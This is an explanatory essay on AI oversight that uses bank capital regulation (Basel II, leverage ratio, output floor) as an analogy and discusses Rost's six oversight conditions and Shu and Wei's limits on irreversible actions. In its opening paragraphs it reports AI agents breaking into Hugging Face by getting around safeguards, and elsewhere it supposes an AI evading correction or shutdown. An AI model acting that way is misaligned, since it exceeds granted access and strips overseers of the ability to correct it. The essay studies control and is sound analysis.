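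They returned to the subject in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. It says that many AI safety researchers saw a failure of alignment that would get worse, while security practitioners saw companies neglecting basic precautions. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* notes that people first discussed such behaviour as agents finding ways around safeguards, and later cited it as evidence that AI may become difficult to control.

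Narayanan and Kapoor think known methods would have prevented the break-in. But they say people will be able to control more capable agents only if companies invest enough in new methods. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how AI companies organise their safety work. In 2025, they had expected market forces to keep people in control, with regulation playing a smaller part. The incidents fit their view that external limits can work, but also show that a leading company may fail to apply limits it already knows about.

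### Letting banks measure their own risk

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its shareholders, who bear losses first. A bank with assets of 100 and capital of 4 can lose 4 before it owes more than it owns.

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international standards that countries write into law. Its first accord, from 1988, required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted for risk. The weights were fixed at 50 percent for most home loans and 100 percent for loans to companies. A loan to a failing company had the same weight as a loan to a sound one, so banks could take more risk and charge more interest without adding capital.

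The Committee published Basel II in 2004 to correct this. Large banks could now use their own models, with a supervisor's approval, to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. More advanced banks also estimated how much they would lose. A formula turned these estimates into risk weights:

required capital = 8% × risk weight × assets

Relying on banks' own estimates of risk was attractive because banks knew their borrowers best. But a lower estimate of risk also reduced the capital a bank needed, so banks had a reason to underestimate it.

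Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the results in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016). German banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the banks' models with loans still under the standard rules. The models predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage point below the actual ones. Loans made under the models had lower risk weights than loans under the standard rules but defaulted more often.

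The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. They had reason to include that risk in the interest rate but not in the estimate they gave their supervisor, because a bank loses money if it sets the rate too low but can hold less capital if it reports a low estimate.

Supervisors had approved the models, so this is some evidence that overseers can miss a failed assumption. But the researchers later detected the error with ordinary statistics, because loan defaults are common enough to provide the data. Overseers of AI can use the same method for common mistakes, but not to check an estimate of catastrophic risk, because they can't wait for enough catastrophes to happen.

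### Limits that ignore the bank's model

In 2012, Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England argued for simpler rules in a speech called *The Dog and the Frisbee*. A dog can catch a frisbee by following a simple rule, without solving the equations of the frisbee's flight. The Basel rules had grown from 30 pages in the first accord to 347 in the second. In a sample of about 100 large banks, capital as a share of total assets on the eve of the 2008 financial crisis helped to distinguish the banks that later failed from those that survived, while the risk-weighted ratio did not do so reliably.

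This evidence is limited because many of the banks did not yet face a binding requirement on the simple ratio, so they had less reason to manipulate it. A measure may predict failure well until banks start trying to satisfy it.

After the crisis, the Basel Committee added two limits. The leverage ratio, agreed in 2010, requires capital of at least 3 percent of a bank's total exposures, with no risk weights. The output floor, agreed in 2017, prevents a bank's models from reducing its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of the figure from the regulators' standard method.

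Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and the standard method gives them a risk weight of 50 percent. The table shows how much capital the bank needs if its own model also gives 50 percent, and if the model gives 20 percent. For simplicity, the example treats all capital as the same kind.

| Rule | Model gives 50% | Model gives 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 8% of assets weighted by the model | 4 | 1.6 |
| Output floor | 2.9 | 2.9 |
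| Leverage ratio of 3% | 3 | 3 |
| Capital the bank needs (the highest figure) | 4 | 3 |

With only the first rule, a more optimistic model would let the bank cut its capital from 4 to 1.6, and a loss of 2 would ruin it. The leverage ratio keeps its capital at 3, so the bank would survive that loss. The supervisor doesn't need to find the mistake in the model, or even suspect one. The leverage ratio, like the EU's computing-power threshold for AI, uses a crude quantity that outsiders can check more easily than the danger itself.

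Because the limit ignores risk, a bank needs the same 3 of capital for government bonds as for speculative loans. The bank in the second column could replace safe assets with risky ones, without adding capital, until its average risk weight reached 37.5 percent (3/8), almost double the original 20 percent. The limit can also discourage useful activity that carries little risk. In 2020, the Federal Reserve temporarily excluded government bonds and deposits at the central bank from the largest American banks' leverage calculations, so that the limit would not stop them from supporting markets during the pandemic.

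A limit on a bank's leverage can miss other risks. Silicon Valley Bank's leverage ratio, which measures capital as a share of assets, was about 8 percent shortly before the bank failed in March 2023. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and its customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day. Supervisors had foreseen some of the trouble. According to the Federal Reserve's review, the bank had not yet resolved 31 supervisory findings, so supervisors failed partly because they did not act on what they knew.

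Supervisors who limit a simple ratio, such as assets to equity, can ignore a bank's opinion of its own risk, but they still need a measurement that the bank can't alter. Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose collapse deepened the 2008 crisis, temporarily moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet around the ends of reporting periods that year. On its preferred measure, it reported assets of about 12 times its equity instead of nearly 14.

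The repair was also slow. The European Union began phasing in the output floor in 2025 and will not finish until 2030, 26 years after Basel II. Regulators had that time because banks' capabilities grew far more slowly than those of AI models do now.

### Six conditions for oversight

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government assume that minds are roughly similar. Citizens can hold officials to account only if they can understand the officials' reasons, judge their performance and contest their decisions. Rost proposes six conditions for giving an institution authority and applies them to an imagined AI with limited official power over people.

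A supervised AI is in a different position from one that governs, but most of the conditions still matter because they depend on whether people can evaluate and correct a more capable party. The table extends them to commercial banks, which Rost doesn't discuss.

| Condition | Commercial banks | A far more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: people can assess the reasons for decisions | Examiners can follow a bank's model, given access and time | People may be unable to follow its reasoning even with full access |
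| Accountability: it discloses, explains and faces penalties | Banks publish accounts, executives answer questions, and authorities can fine them | Nobody may be able to judge its explanations, and fines affect the developer |
| Corrigibility: people can correct or stop it | Authorities can remove managers or close the bank | It might evade correction or shutdown |
| Non-domination: people can effectively contest its power | Legislatures can change the rules, although banks lobby them | People may have the right to overrule it but not the practical ability |
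| Subsidiarity: it has authority only where necessary | A licence limits what the bank may do | Each success creates pressure to give it more tasks |
| Resilience: the wider system can survive its failure | Only partly, as the 2008 crisis showed | Many organisations may depend on the same model |

On legitimacy, Rost distinguishes secrecy from reasoning that people can't understand. In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a commercial program's estimate of whether an offender would commit another crime, provided they were warned about its limits. The developer kept the program's method as a trade secret, but experts could have understood it if they had seen it. Most bank models are likewise secret but understandable to experts. A much more capable AI might use reasoning that people couldn't understand even if it were fully disclosed.

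The Roman dictatorship is an older precedent for corrigibility. In 458 BC, Rome gave Cincinnatus a dictator's powers to deal with a military emergency, and he resigned after 16 days. Rost argues that such arrangements worked because the dictator's advantage in ability was limited, his community expected him to step down, and he faced real consequences if he refused. Bankers also face disgrace, lawsuits or prison, but an AI might not care about social expectations or punishment.

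Rost's most important claim is that these protections can fail together. If a central bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still question its governor and later appoint someone else. But if people can't evaluate an AI at all, they lose legitimacy, accountability and non-domination at once, because all three require that ability. OpenAI's layers of protection can also fail together if one capability defeats several of them.

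Rost thinks some of the failures could be overcome. Technical progress might solve the problems of accountability and corrigibility. Better institutions might handle subsidiarity and resilience, for example by having several AI systems check one another. Legitimacy and non-domination would require new political theory.

The argument is partly circular. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for existing checks to work, so those checks fail almost by definition. Rost answers a different charge of circularity, that democratic standards are bound to condemn a superhuman ruler, by pointing out that existing institutions get mixed results on the same six conditions. This reply is fair, but it doesn't help anyone decide when the gap between overseers and an actual AI system has changed from manageable to radical.

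Accountability may also be easier to preserve than the table suggests, because regulators can fine a bank for a bad risk model without asking whether the model is to blame. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to OpenAI, objecting that the word "rogue" draws attention away from the company's design of the test environment and its managers' decisions. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are now investigating the incident. Penalties can make a developer use existing controls it had neglected, but not controls that haven't been invented yet.

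The analogy with banks is therefore strongest when the overseer lacks information. Supervisors can demand documents, hire former bankers and learn how a bank's model works, and the people on both sides think in similar ways. Similarly, in experiments, debate helped judges who lacked access to a text much more than judges who lacked ability. Bank supervision offers little evidence that people could judge a system whose reasoning none of them can follow. The leverage ratio is more encouraging because it doesn't require that judgement.

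### Limiting actions that nobody can undo

A similar limit for AI would restrict what a system can do, whatever its reasons. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, propose three such boundaries:

- An AI system has no authority to take decisions that are very costly to reverse, such as using force or shutting down critical infrastructure.
- It has no direct control of critical resources, including weapons, large computing clusters and privileged passwords.
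- It can't expand its own abilities or permissions beyond a small rate that outsiders have set, unless they approve.

They measure a system's control over events by multiplying four quantities:

control = decisions per day × average impact × reach × share that takes effect without real outside review

Reach is the number of places where each decision applies. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions a day with an average impact of 2, and each applies in 5 places. If 5 percent are final, meaning they take effect without real review, the AI's control is 500. A human board makes 10 decisions a day, all final, each with an impact of 100 in one place, so its control is 1,000. If the AI becomes ten times faster, its control rises to 5,000 and exceeds the board's. If none of the AI's decisions are final, its control stays at zero at any speed.

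The numbers are only illustrative, since impact has no agreed unit, but they show why Shu and Wei want to remove authority over irreversible decisions completely. The effects of even a small permitted share can grow large as the system gets faster.

Shu and Wei present a theorem that people keep control as long as all three boundaries hold. It doesn't require proof that an AI is always correct, which is an advantage over demands for perfect prediction. But it assumes that the boundaries hold at all times, which is hard to ensure. The third boundary also limits only how fast a system's authority grows. A system allowed to gain one unit of authority a month could have 120 more after ten years, so outsiders would need to cap the total as well.

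The boundaries may weaken without anyone deciding to abandon them. An organisation first asks an AI for recommendations, then lets it carry out the low-risk ones, gives it more tools, and eventually lets it handle exceptions. Each step saves time. Staff leave, the remaining employees lose practice, and other software comes to depend on the AI's output. Returning the work to people then becomes expensive.

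Human approval can become a formality in the same way. A reviewer working an eight-hour day has 12 minutes per proposal if there are 40, but only about 14 seconds if there are 2,000. The organisation can still say that a person approved every action, even though the reviewer had no time to understand any of them. Shu and Wei say that such ratification doesn't preserve human control, which requires that people be able to reconstruct the reasons for a decision, reverse it and interrupt the system.

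A limit can withstand careless review if it doesn't depend on the reviewer's judgement. If a company requires a person to approve each deletion of data, the protection depends on that person's attention. If the system also cannot alter or delete backups for 30 days, a careless approval does much less harm, because staff have a month to notice the loss. Basel II relied on the first kind of protection when supervisors approved banks' models, while the leverage ratio is closer to the second.

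Some actions can't be undone. Nobody can recall instructions for a biological weapon once they are public, so a reviewer who can't judge whether a document contains them has to refuse it, and will sometimes refuse valuable research. Steps that are harmless individually can also do irreversible damage together. Each withdrawal from Silicon Valley Bank was routine, but the total destroyed the bank. A limit on the total can help even when nobody understands the cause. American stock exchanges, for example, normally halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent before the last part of the trading day.

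Shu and Wei offer no data, but they suggest measuring how often people override an AI's proposals. A low rate could mean either that the AI is reliable or that the reviewers have stopped paying attention. Airports face a similar problem with baggage screeners, and some insert false images of weapons into the X-rays to see who notices. A developer could plant bad proposals among an AI's real ones and count how many the reviewers reject. This would show whether reviewers were approving proposals without checking them, although people can plant only the kinds of error they already know how to make.
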